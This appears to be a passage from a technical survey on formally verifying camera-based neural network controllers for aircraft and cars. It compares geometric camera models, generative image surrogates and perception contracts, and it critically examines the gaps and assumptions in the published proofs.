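Researchers can write the camera model itself as a neural network instead of computing sets of images. Mitra and colleagues describe NNLander-VeriF, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry developed for aircraft that land by camera. NNLander-VeriF joins a network that computes the runway image to the network that controls the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as input and produces a command, so a network verifier has to consider ranges of only a few state variables instead of ranges of pixels.

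The camera network is specific to one environment, so another runway needs a new network. Habeeb and colleagues add that NNLander-VeriF uses black-and-white pixels and a runway made of simple shapes. Its analysis is also conservative, so a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, show in detail how network layers can draw a flat object. For each pixel and each edge of a polygon, they compute a number C whose sign depends on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside the polygon if all these numbers have the same sign, which is the case when

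|C₁| + … + |Cₙ| = |C₁ + … + Cₙ|

With the values 3, 5 and 2, both sides equal 10 and the pixel is inside. With 3, 5 and −2, the sides are 10 and 6, and the pixel is outside. Two ReLU neurons produce each absolute value, since |C| = max(C, 0) + max(−C, 0). The parameters come from the camera's data sheet and the object's dimensions, so the model needs no training, but it is large. At 640×480 pixels, its biggest layer has 6.1 million neurons for a road sign with 9 corners and 47.3 million for runway markings with 76 corners.

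The simulator-based approach of Girard-Satabin and colleagues would cover a whole driving simulator rather than a single runway or sign, but their 2020 demonstration was far simpler. The images had 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 pixels, and the researchers wrote the description of the simulator by hand. They proved that a small network never misses an obstacle in the lower half of the image. The fastest solver took 0.04 seconds for 3×3 images, 30 seconds for 5×5 and 434 seconds for 7×7. Three other solvers failed to settle the 7×7 case within an hour. The researchers counted 19,650 possible 7×7 images, few enough to run the network on each one. They left encoding a realistic simulator to future work.

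### Error bounds from geometry

Santa Cruz and colleagues use their camera model to bound the error of a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation (its pose) from an image of a known flat object. They render the object from a regular grid of poses, record the network's largest error on those images, and then extend the result to the poses in between. Their bound is

error ≤ (η + δ)·(L_c·L_n + 1) + ε

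- ε is the largest error on the grid.
- η is the spacing of the grid.
- δ is the largest distance between two poses that give the same image.
- L_c limits how much the image changes per unit of camera movement.
- L_n limits how much the estimate changes per unit of change in the image.

For the road sign, the grid has 1.58 million poses with a spacing of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. The position bound is 50·(0.1651 + 1) + 375.4, or about 434 millimetres. For a model of runway markings 30 centimetres long, the grid has 5.83 million poses and the bound is 2,033 millimetres. At the paper's rendering speeds, producing the images takes about an hour and a half for the sign and 50 hours for the runway.

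These bounds are loose. The camera positions for the runway lie in a box 1.2 metres wide, 1.2 metres high and 2.8 metres deep. An estimator that ignored the image and always returned the centre of the box would have a straight-line error of at most 1,637 millimetres. The network's error is usually far below its bound, with a median of 128 millimetres.

The proof also has a gap, because it needs a finite L_c and none exists. A black-and-white image changes in jumps, so two poses on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close while their images still differ by at least one pixel. The calculation nevertheless sets L_c to 1. It also sets δ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, although the paper explains that poses less than a pixel apart inevitably do. The proof therefore does not establish the bound for poses between the grid points, and the tests on synthetic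 images used only poses on the grid. A repaired proof could replace L_c·η with the largest change in the image between any pose and the nearest grid pose, but somebody would have to calculate that change.

On the sign, the best of five standard geometric methods had a median position error of 3.7 millimetres, against 57.3 for the network. But the sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, and four of the five methods sometimes got its orientation wrong by more than 60 degrees. They also gave no usable answer for 14 to 30% of the poses. The network gave an answer every time, and its orientation error never exceeded 12 degrees, partly because the researchers had excluded the ambiguous orientations from its operating region.

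### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

All these methods must be given the triangles or polygons that make up the scene. Habeeb and colleagues suggest building them from surveys of real places, such as test tracks. A newer option is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match photographs.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) presents a method for bounding all the images of such a scene over a continuous range of camera poses. If the camera may move 10 centimetres sideways, the method produces one image with the lowest possible value of every pixel and one with the highest. The aim is to prove, for example, that no object comes into view while the camera turns through a given angle. The method can also allow for uncertainty in the scene.

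The order of the blobs makes a pixel's colour hard to bound tightly, because the renderer blends them from front to back and each blob's contribution depends on what is in front of it. Suppose two blobs each block 60% of the light. The front one contributes 60% of the pixel's colour, and the back one contributes 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24%. If the camera's movement can reverse their order, each may contribute anything from 24% to 60%. A bound that treats them separately allows both to contribute 60%, which is impossible. *Abstract Rendering* identifies this merging of possible orders as a source of overly conservative bounds.

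A bound on the rendered images also does not establish how well the reconstruction matches the real place. Mitra and colleagues report the same problem in a study that predicts a robot's next camera image using a neural radiance field, another way of reconstructing a scene from photographs. That study lists bounds on the reconstruction error as future work.

### Which assumptions can be relaxed?

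The methods assume a known, motionless scene in fixed light and an ideal, clean lens. To support the use of synthetic scenes, Habeeb and colleagues cite a study in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a test track. That is encouraging for testing, but about one in fifteen of the runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

The assumption that the lens has no distortion is the easiest to relax, because engineers can measure distortion once and add it to the projection formula. Straight edges then become curves, so the regions no longer have flat sides and the problem becomes harder for the solver. Rotation also has known formulas. In both drone studies, the camera faces the same way even when the drone changes direction, whereas a car's camera turns with the car. Adding orientation increases the state from three numbers to six.

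Changes in light are harder to include. An interval image could allow for them with a wider colour range at every corner of every triangle, but the network verifier would then have to handle uncertainty in all the pixels instead of mainly those near edges. If the light dims by 10%, a white pixel changes by about 25 of its 255 levels. Moving shadows would also add new edges.

To account for dirt and noise, Santa Cruz and colleagues allow any n pixels to be wrong and add L_n·√n to the bound. A drop that hides 1% of a 640×480 image affects at most 3,072 pixels and adds about 9 millimetres to the bound for the sign. The addition is small because they limit how strongly the network reacts to its input, which may also contribute to its large errors on clean images. Their noise limit does not cover a large object in front of the sign or an overall change in lighting.

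Moving objects multiply the number of cases the verifier must check. If another car adds two position coordinates and a heading, and the verifier divides each into ten ranges, there are a thousand times as many. Both drone studies leave moving obstacles to future work.

Unknown objects are the hardest to include, because geometry can only describe what somebody has measured. Santa Cruz and colleagues partly avoid the problem by dividing the possible poses into cells and, for each cell, masking out every pixel that the target could not occupy. Objects in the masked pixels then have no effect, but the effect of objects in the remaining pixels must stay within the noise limit. They tried this on 1,320 frames from a real camera with other objects in view, with positions limited to a range 20 centimetres high and 20 centimetres deep. In the twelve frames they present, the errors are within the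 certified bounds.

Geometry therefore suits tasks in which the relevant object is flat, has known dimensions and stays in one place. Runway markings fit well because a published standard sets their dimensions. A surveyed road sign used as a landmark can also fit. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their model of a sign with real camera images, the modelled corners were within about three pixels of the real ones at 640×480. A painted line in a warehouse is also a reasonable case, as long as the model includes everything else the camera captures there.

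A marked traffic lane is less suitable for geometric modelling. The width and colour of the lines are predictable, but paint wears off, other vehicles hide it, and the network also processes the rest of the image. A geometric model for pedestrian detection would need to include the shape, clothing and posture of everyone who might cross the road.

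## Can a learned image generator stand in for the camera?

A generative surrogate is learned from examples, so it does not need the measured description of everything in view that a geometric camera model requires. Engineers collect many images, record the true state for each one, and train a neural network (the generator) to produce a plausible image for any state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used such a generator in a closed-loop proof for a taxiing aircraft, and later work on braking cars builds on their method.

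### Joining the generator to the controller

The generator is a learned version of the sensor surrogate g(s, z). Katz and colleagues feed its image into the perception network p to form a single network, p(g(s, z)). The image is an internal layer of this network, so nobody has to describe the set of possible images in pixels, and verification only has to cover ranges of s and z.

The aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance y from the centre line and its heading error θ. A network computes estimates ŷ and θ̂ from the image of a camera on the right wing, and the controller sets the steering angle to −0.74ŷ − 0.44θ̂ degrees. If the aircraft is parallel to the runway but 5 metres to one side, it steers back at 3.7 degrees. Although the images have only 8×16 grey pixels, this network has 128 inputs, while the joined network has four (y, θ and the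 two numbers in z).

The numbers in z account for whatever changes the image while y and θ stay the same. Here that is mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether the camera captures a dash of the centre line or a gap. During training, z is random noise with no assigned meaning, and the generator learns some use for it.

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, all from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from recorded ones, while the second network learns to tell them apart. Most verifiers could not handle the generator, so the researchers trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 ReLU neurons, to copy its images.

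The proof divides the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of z, and the equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft can reach next. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line and within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and then stops changing, so the result holds for all later times.

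### Are the real images among the generated ones?

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To find out how well these represent the recorded images, Katz and colleagues calculate, for each recorded image oᵢ and its state sᵢ,

dᵢ = min over z of ‖g(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖

The recall measure uses the distance from each recorded image to the closest image the generator g can produce in the same state. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall is the share of recorded images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. A verifier can compute this minimum distance because g is a neural network.

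The measure detected a serious fault in one generator. Katz and colleagues had trained two versions of the simplified generator, and one produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. This is an example of mode collapse, a common failure of GAN training in which the generator fools the other network with a small subset of the images. A proof with this version would have left out the moments when a dash is in view. The faulty version had larger distances than the other, which the researchers used for the proof.

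Recall is the right metric because verification doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce, while extra images only make the result more conservative. But recall counts a real image as covered if it is close to a generated one, and the perception network may respond very differently to the two. The researchers also measured recall on the training images, so it doesn't show whether the generator can produce weather or lighting absent from those images.

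After seeing early verification results, they cut the range of each number in z from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced images with visual faults when z was near the edge of its range. This removed 36% of the possible noise values. Recall hardly changed, which supports the decision, but the cut could also have removed realistic images that the training data happened not to include.

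### Keeping the reachable set small

The joined network makes it possible to state what to prove, but the reachable set can still grow so large that the proof fails. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) attributes this growth to two causes.

One source of imprecision arises within a single time step. The method by Katz and colleagues computes a range of steering angles for a cell and then combines it with the range of headings, without tracking which angle goes with which heading. An aircraft pointing to the right normally gets a command to steer left, but the separate ranges also allow it to steer further right. Cai and colleagues therefore also add the equations of motion to the network, so the analysis goes directly from one state to the next.

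The other cause is rounding between steps. After each step, the method replaces the reachable set with all the grid cells that the set touches. Cai and colleagues reduce the rounding by unrolling the loop. They chain several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one network, with new noise inputs for each copy, and round only at the end. On the runway, the final reachable set covered 661 cells with the original method, 383 when they included the equations of motion in the network, and 240 when they also unrolled two steps.

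They then applied the method to emergency braking. The starting distances run from 0 to 60 metres and the speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The generator turns a distance and four noise numbers into a 32×32 grayscale image.

Analysis one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is 60 metres away and almost stationary. A car in that cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step, but this is enough to touch the neighbouring cell, and rounding then adds that whole cell to the reachable set. The set can therefore advance by 0.6 metres every 0.05 seconds, as if the car were travelling at 12 metres per second. Analysis with two steps between roundings proved 384 cells safe, and with three steps 2,669. Simulations found a crash in 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 were neither proved safe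 nor found to crash.

The proof became easier when the controller chose commands less often, because the analysis then had fewer roundings to make. At ten commands a second instead of twenty, only 7.4% of the cells remained open, and at five a second, only 3.5%. The car was no safer at the lower rates, where simulations produced slightly more crashes.

### How bounds pass through the joined network

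The simplest way to bound a network's output is to calculate a separate range for each neuron, layer by layer. With images, these ranges quickly become too wide, because one change in the state affects many pixels together. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, that one pixel has brightness x and another 1 − x, and that the controller adds the two. The sum is always 1, but calculating it from a separate range of 0 to 1 for each pixel gives a range of 0 to 2.

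Better verifiers bound each neuron above and below with linear formulas in the original inputs. In the example, x cancels and the verifier gets exactly 1. A ReLU neuron isn't linear, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. If its input y lies between −1 and 3, the output is at most 0.75·(y + 1). That bound is exact at both ends, but at y = 0 it allows 0.75 when the true output is 0. Splitting the cell narrows the range of y, which shrinks the gap.

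Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared the two approaches on a braking car and three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Separate ranges gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.8 to 53 times as wide as those from linear formulas. In the braking problem, they found that the generator and controller caused 62% of the remaining excess width for the smallest sets of starting states and 84% for the larger ones, and the car's motion caused the rest.

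### Generating one image for each state

Geng and colleagues argue that the noise inputs are part of the problem because their range has no physical basis, so the verifier has to consider images that the camera may never produce. They remove the noise and train a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. They call it a deterministic world model, where a world model is a network that learns to predict what a system will observe.

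To train the generator, they also cover one patch of a recorded image at a time, measure how much the controller's action changes, and give more weight to errors in the patches that change it more. A second term in the training objective penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and recorded images.

The table gives the results for a car that starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle. The last column is the average width of the range computed for the safety margin, so a smaller number means a more precise proof.

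| Generator | Mean squared pixel error | Mean error in the braking command | Width of the safety-margin range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with noise | 0.0254 | 0.123 | 1.83 m |
| No noise, trained on pixels only | 0.0077 | 0.026 | 0.57 m |
| No noise, trained on pixels and actions | 0.0080 | 0.025 | 0.48 m |

The improvement partly depends on how Geng and colleagues define the problem. They describe the camera as a function that gives one image for each state, and under that definition the noise inputs are only a burden. On a road, the image at 20 metres differs between noon and dusk. A generator that produces only one image per distance can't represent both, so its narrow bounds may leave out real behaviour.

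Training on the controller's actions also ties the generator to that controller. When Geng and colleagues gave the action term a very large weight, the images became much less accurate, although the actions stayed close. They observe that the generator then fits the controller rather than the camera. If developers retrained the controller, they could no longer rely on such a generator and would lose one of the main advantages of a sensor surrogate.

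### Inputs with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues still let the images vary, but they replace the noise with measurable quantities. In their colour model of the braking scene, z is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded this altitude with every training image, so the generator learned what the scene looks like at each value.

The state passes through a series of layers that build up the image. The sun's altitude enters near the end and changes a feature h of the image to

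h′ = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z, each plus a constant. The state thus determines the layout of the scene, and the sun mainly determines its appearance. This is convenient for a verifier, but it is also a simplification. The sun's altitude can strengthen or weaken patterns that the state has placed in the image, but it can't move them, so a shadow that lengthens as the sun sets is hard to represent.

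The formula multiplies two uncertain quantities, and the verifier needs linear bounds on their product. Suppose the multiplier m = 1 + γ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h between 0.2 and 0.4. Then m − 0.5 and h − 0.2 are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (m − 0.5)·(h − 0.2) ≥ 0 gives

m·h ≥ 0.2m + 0.5h − 0.1

which is a linear lower bound. The other corners of the two ranges give another lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way. Akinwande and colleagues chose the rest of the generator's layers for the same purpose. For example, they avoided types of normalisation that divide by a quantity calculated from the input, because verifiers bound such divisions loosely.

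When the generator's input is a physical quantity, such as the sun's altitude, readers can tell which conditions a proof covers. They can't tell whether a proof for four noise numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 includes a low sun. A proof for sun altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees includes noon and sunset, but not night, rain or a dirty lens, so it can be compared with the vehicle's operational design domain. If the proof fails for the full range but succeeds above 20 degrees, the manufacturer could restrict the vehicle to times when the sun is that high. However, the guarantee is wrong if the images generated for 10 degrees don't resemble the road when the sun is that low.

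In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) make the general case for physically meaningful inputs, arguing that proofs over numbers without a physical meaning provide no guarantee about the physical world.

Labels can be steering actions instead of physical quantities. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train one network to compress driving images into short codes and another to restore them. They group the codes into regions by the steering action in the recordings, then verify, for example, that the controller steers left on every image restored from the "left" region. The labels show which kind of situation a proof covers, but the method checks single decisions and not whole drives because the codes don't contain the car's position.

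### Results on the braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues applied a new verification procedure to the same 10,000 braking cells. Their complete grayscale result uses the GAN by Cai and colleagues, whose noise inputs are unlabelled. Only the colour result uses a generator that takes the sun's altitude as an input.

| Generator | Verification by | Proved safe | Crash found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
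| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, with the sun's altitude | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

In the complete grayscale result, 3,774 of the safe cells, more than half, needed an analysis that also works backwards from the crash. It calculates which states could still lead to a crash in the remaining time and shows that the car can't be in any of them. This helps because a reachable set computed only forwards becomes looser with every step. Unrolling several steps, which the results of Cai and colleagues depended on, settled only three cells that the forward analysis had left undecided.

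The number of crash cells is a poor measure of the perception network's performance. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. Nearly a third of the starting states in the grid lead to a crash even if the car brakes fully from the first moment, so most of the 3,464 crash cells would contain a crash even with perfect perception. A cell also counts as a crash cell if just one starting state in it leads to a crash.

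The colour result is partial, and Akinwande and colleagues had to replace two networks to get it. They replaced the original colour generator, a GAN with 3.86 million parameters, because the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor. They replaced the perception network because the original contains an attention layer, which relates every part of the image to every other part, and no efficient way of bounding such layers exists yet. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells. They had used 550 GPU-hours and estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600, compared with 1,043 for the grayscale grid.

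A comparison of perception networks shows what the replacement costs. Each network had about 10 GPU-hours on the same block of cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Mean distance error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional replacement | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small network with attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

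The most accurate network was the hardest to verify, and the network with the most proved cells had distance errors more than twice as large as the most accurate one's.

### Similar pixels are not coverage

Akinwande and colleagues evaluate their generators with two scores on images not used in training. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

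| Scene | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Simplified GAN by Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Runway | Largest model by Akinwande and colleagues | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN by Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | Model by Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN by Cai and colleagues | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
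| Braking, colour | Model by Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The new generators score better in every scene, although the comparison favours them somewhat. The colour model received the sun's altitude for each test image, while the GANs ran with their noise set to the middle of its range. Cai and colleagues also did not publish their training images, so their GANs may have learned from different views. Even the best braking score corresponds to a typical error of 30 brightness levels out of 255. The only complete braking proof relies on the generator with the lowest structural similarity in the table.

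High image-quality scores would not establish coverage, because coverage depends on the perception network's output, not on the pixels. For example, Geng and colleagues trained two generators for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The one trained on pixels alone had a slightly lower pixel error than the one also trained on actions (0.0023 against 0.0029), but its error in the control command was more than 13 times as large.

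The scores also use a single generated image for each real one, whereas coverage concerns all the images that the generator allows in a state. A more direct test, though still on a sample, would take each held-out image, calculate the range of distance estimates over all sun altitudes, and check whether the estimate from the real image falls inside. Katz and colleagues found that the perception network's estimates had similar errors on recorded and generated images, but similar errors overall don't show that each estimate from a real image lies in the permitted range.

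The grayscale proof may also cover too narrow a range of noise. Cai and colleagues limit each of the four noise numbers to ±0.01, but they describe the generator's noise as following a standard normal distribution, with typical values around ±1. If they trained the generator that way, only about one random draw in 250 million falls within those limits. The proof may then cover hardly more variation than it would for a generator that produces one image per distance.

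All the recorded images in the aircraft and braking studies come from simulators, and the colour braking images come from one simulated town. Even if the generator copies the simulator perfectly, its images will still differ from a real camera's. Like Akinwande and colleagues, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

Announcements can obscure whether a guarantee covers the real system or only the surrogate. *New preprint*, a University of Florida ECE laboratory page, describes an earlier version of the work by Geng and colleagues and reports that the team transferred its guarantees to "the real image-based system". In the later version, Geng and colleagues limit their certificates to the surrogate and leave the transfer to future work. Their "real" camera images were also simulated.

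### Can larger world models help?

A more realistic generator needs more inputs, such as fog, wet asphalt and the colour of the obstacle. Each input widens the set of images that the verifier has to bound or adds another dimension to split. Geng and colleagues ran into this problem when they added two unknowns to their braking example, the strength of the brakes and the car's deceleration without braking. Their best method left 56% of the starting set unproved after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. Longer runs would prove more, but Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

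Peper and colleagues suggest dividing the image among several small generators, each responsible for one object, so that engineers can verify them separately. In their test with a pole on a cart, three generators had 28% fewer parameters in total than a single one, but the average squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. In a lunar-landing game, the number of parameters fell by 78%, but the structural similarity dropped from 0.87 to 0.63. They note that dividing the image becomes harder with more objects, as in traffic with cars and pedestrians.

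Developers of self-driving cars already use much richer world models. Peper and colleagues mention DriveDreamer, which generates realistic driving videos, and OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around the car will be occupied. Such models can show far more varied scenes than a 32×32 image of one obstacle. But they usually work with a long internal code z instead of a labelled state, and predict the next code from the current one. To use one in a proof about distance and speed, engineers would need a translation ν from codes to physical states that satisfies

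ν(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(ν(z))

Here dyn is the model's prediction and dyn_phys is the real motion. If a code translates to 20 metres and 10 metres per second, the code 0.05 seconds later must translate to 19.5 metres and the correct new speed. Peper and colleagues found no existing world model that was fully interpretable in this sense.

Size is the more immediate obstacle, since a generator with 3.86 million parameters was already too large for the verifier, and video models are much larger. Video models could still make falsification more useful. Akinwande and colleagues cite work on two-armed robots as evidence that failures found in world models can also occur in real systems. Engineers can check such a failure by reproducing the situation on a test track. They have no comparable check for a proof, because the analysis omits any dangerous image that the model can't generate.

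## Can perception be replaced by a bound on its error?

An error bound is an output surrogate that gives the set M(s) of estimates the proof must allow for in each state s. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, explains the benefits of treating the camera and the network as one unit. There are about 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224×224 pixels, a common input size, while a lane-keeping network may output only two numbers. The combined unit is also easier to specify, because the car's position determines the correct distance from the lane centre.

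### One radius for every state

The simplest error bound is a single radius r, with |ŝ − s| ≤ r in every state. It works poorly if the errors are much larger in some states than in others.

Suppose that a network's distance error is at most 5% of the true distance. The error can reach 5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so a fixed error radius that holds at every distance up to 100 metres must be at least 5 metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop. With the 5-metre radius, the controller must brake when the estimate falls to 11.25 metres to be sure of stopping, and the proof must also allow for an underestimate that makes the car brake 16.25 metres from the obstacle. With the 5% bound, the controller can wait until the estimate falls to 6.56 metres, and the car starts braking no more than about 6.9 metres from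 the obstacle. A 1-metre radius would also allow later braking, but it would not cover all the network's possible errors beyond 20 metres.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract lets the permitted error depend on the state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it for a set of states, a set of starting states and a set E of environmental conditions, such as a range of light levels. The contract M must meet two obligations:

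- Conformance: in every one of the states, and under every condition in E, the real estimate belongs to M(s). This is coverage, limited to the states and conditions that the contract names.
- Correctness: if the estimate may be any value in M(s), every run from the starting states is safe.

If both hold and the set of states includes every state the vehicle can reach, the vehicle is safe under the conditions in E. The set can be a very rough over-approximation of the reachable states.

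Enlarging M makes conformance easier and correctness harder, so researchers usually guarantee correctness and measure conformance on data. Measuring conformance requires the true state, which is available in a simulator but not during a drive. However, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) presents a way to use a contract in reverse, to infer the possible states from the estimate.

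### Making the contract safe by construction

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, let the data determine where each set M(s) is centred and the safety requirement determine how large it is. Their main example is a simulated electric vehicle that drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a 512×256 image, and further software calculates the car's distance d from the lane centre and its heading ψ relative to the lane. Ten times a second, the controller sets the steering angle to

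ψ + arctan(0.45·d / 2.8)

up to a limit of 35 degrees either way.

The proof uses a tracking error, √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians. This error must never grow from one step to the next, which keeps the car in its lane.

1. Divide the states into cells. The grid covers positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees from the lane's direction, with 40, 80 or 160 cells.
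2. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the average estimate from the true values. This corrects for bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left.
3. Find the estimate closest to this average that would make the controller increase the tracking error from some state in the cell. An optimisation program does this using the equations of the controller and the car.
4. Let M(s) contain every estimate that is closer to the average than that one.

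Every estimate in M(s) therefore leads to a safe command. As an additional check, the researchers inserted M into the C code of the controller and the car model and verified the code with CBMC, a program checker. The calculation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

Because the data don't affect the size of M(s), real estimates can fall outside it. Hsieh and colleagues define precision as the share of estimates that fall inside M(s). They measured it in each cell on at least 300 simulated images of roads with different numbers of lanes, by day and at dawn.

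### Lanes and crop rows

On the finest grid, several lane-tracking cells had a measured precision above 90%. Smaller cells help because a linear formula fits the estimates better over a short range, and because the worst state in a cell limits the size of M for the whole cell. Precision also rose when the researchers tested only two-lane roads, where the estimates varied less.

Precision fell to zero around the lane centre. A perfectly centred and aligned car has a tracking error of zero, so any steering makes the error grow and only an exact estimate is acceptable. A car that follows its lane well spends most of its time near the centre, and the proof doesn't carry over to the real car if coverage fails there. Hsieh and colleagues nevertheless consider the low precision there harmless because a centred car is safe. They relaxed the requirement to let the tracking error grow as long as it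 stays below 1.27. This removed the low precision around the centre but not in two corners of the grid, which contain states that really are unsafe.

The second example is a small robot that drives between rows of crops, using a camera and a different network. It must stay within 0.38 metres of the middle and within 30 degrees of the row's direction. The images covered three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. Hsieh and colleagues present the precision as colour-coded maps without numbers. As in the lane example, precision is low where the tracking error is close to zero and higher on finer grids. The similarity suggests that the gap comes from the requirement rather than a weakness of LaneNet.

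### What a precision below 100% leaves unproved

If the precision is 90%, one estimate in ten falls outside M, and the proof doesn't cover the command that follows. At ten commands a second, that averages one uncovered command every second. An exact abstraction would need a precision of 100%, so high precision in a cell doesn't justify Hsieh and colleagues' claim that M is "likely to be an exact abstraction" of the real perception system there.

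The measurement also has a sampling error. For N independent images, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true precision ≥ measured precision − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

With N = 300 and δ = 0.1, the last term is 0.062, so a measured precision of 90% shows only that the true precision is at least 83.8%. This bound holds with 90% confidence for each cell separately, so on a grid of 160 cells it could be wrong in 16 of them on average. More images would reduce the sampling error, but no finite number can show that the precision is exactly 100%.

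However, many estimates outside M may be harmless, because the nearest unsafe estimate limits M in every direction, even those where much larger errors would be safe. Hsieh and colleagues warn against interpreting precision as the probability that the system is safe. They sampled states and conditions evenly, whereas a real car encounters some far more often than others.

They also tested M by simulating 50 three-second drives with estimates drawn at random from it and 50 with estimates from LaneNet. The average tracking errors were similar, which supports M only as a description of typical behaviour.

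### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

A contract can also help define the operational design domain. For a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, Li and colleagues started with a wide range of conditions and removed the bad ones until they could prove safety for the rest. A network finds certain points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The conditions are the brightness of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun to the runway, from −6 to 34 degrees.

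Their algorithm fits M to sampled estimates, sizing it to contain a specified share of them, and then computes the reachable set. If only part of this set leaves the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting states, removes the conditions with large errors, and fits a new M. If the whole set leaves the boxes at some step, it reports a counterexample.

After 12 rounds, the remaining conditions were provably safe for any system that conforms to M. The algorithm had removed much of the range with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a region where ambient light was nearly normal (0.95 to 1.1) but the sun, at 14 to 23 degrees, caused glare that hid the runway points. At the same sun angles, landing was safe in ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the dim light. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle could not capture this interaction.

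In the safe conditions, 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates conformed to M. The researchers then simulated 30 landings, all of which met the requirement. About 410 of the 30,000 estimates in these landings, or 14 per landing, fell outside M, yet only one landing left the computed reachable set. The over-approximation evidently compensated for most of the errors that M did not cover. However, 30 successes in 30 landings are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Eight of ten landings under the removed conditions violated the requirement, so the algorithm had mostly removed conditions that were dangerous.

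The same method gave a weaker result for a simulated racing drone that flies through gates in fog and dim light. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues aimed for a conformance of only 70%. All 20 test flights in the safe conditions stayed inside the reachable set, and 19 of 20 flights outside those conditions failed. The drone's software combines each image with earlier ones, so its estimate depends on the flight so far as well as the current state. They therefore sampled along the planned route, which makes the contract specific to that route.

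### Deriving the requirement without modelling perception

Verifiers can also work out what perception must do before collecting any data about it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed proving the rest of the system safe under an assumption about the neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the weakest such assumption, which rules out an output only if it could make the system unsafe. The system is therefore safe if and only if its perception component satisfies this assumption.

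In one example, an aircraft must stay on a taxiway that extends 8 metres to each side of the centre line, and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from the taxiway's direction. The model divides position and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates of the state. The algorithm combines the controller with the aircraft's motion and allows any estimate at every step. It then works backwards from the failures to find the estimates that would make a failure unavoidable, and forbids them.

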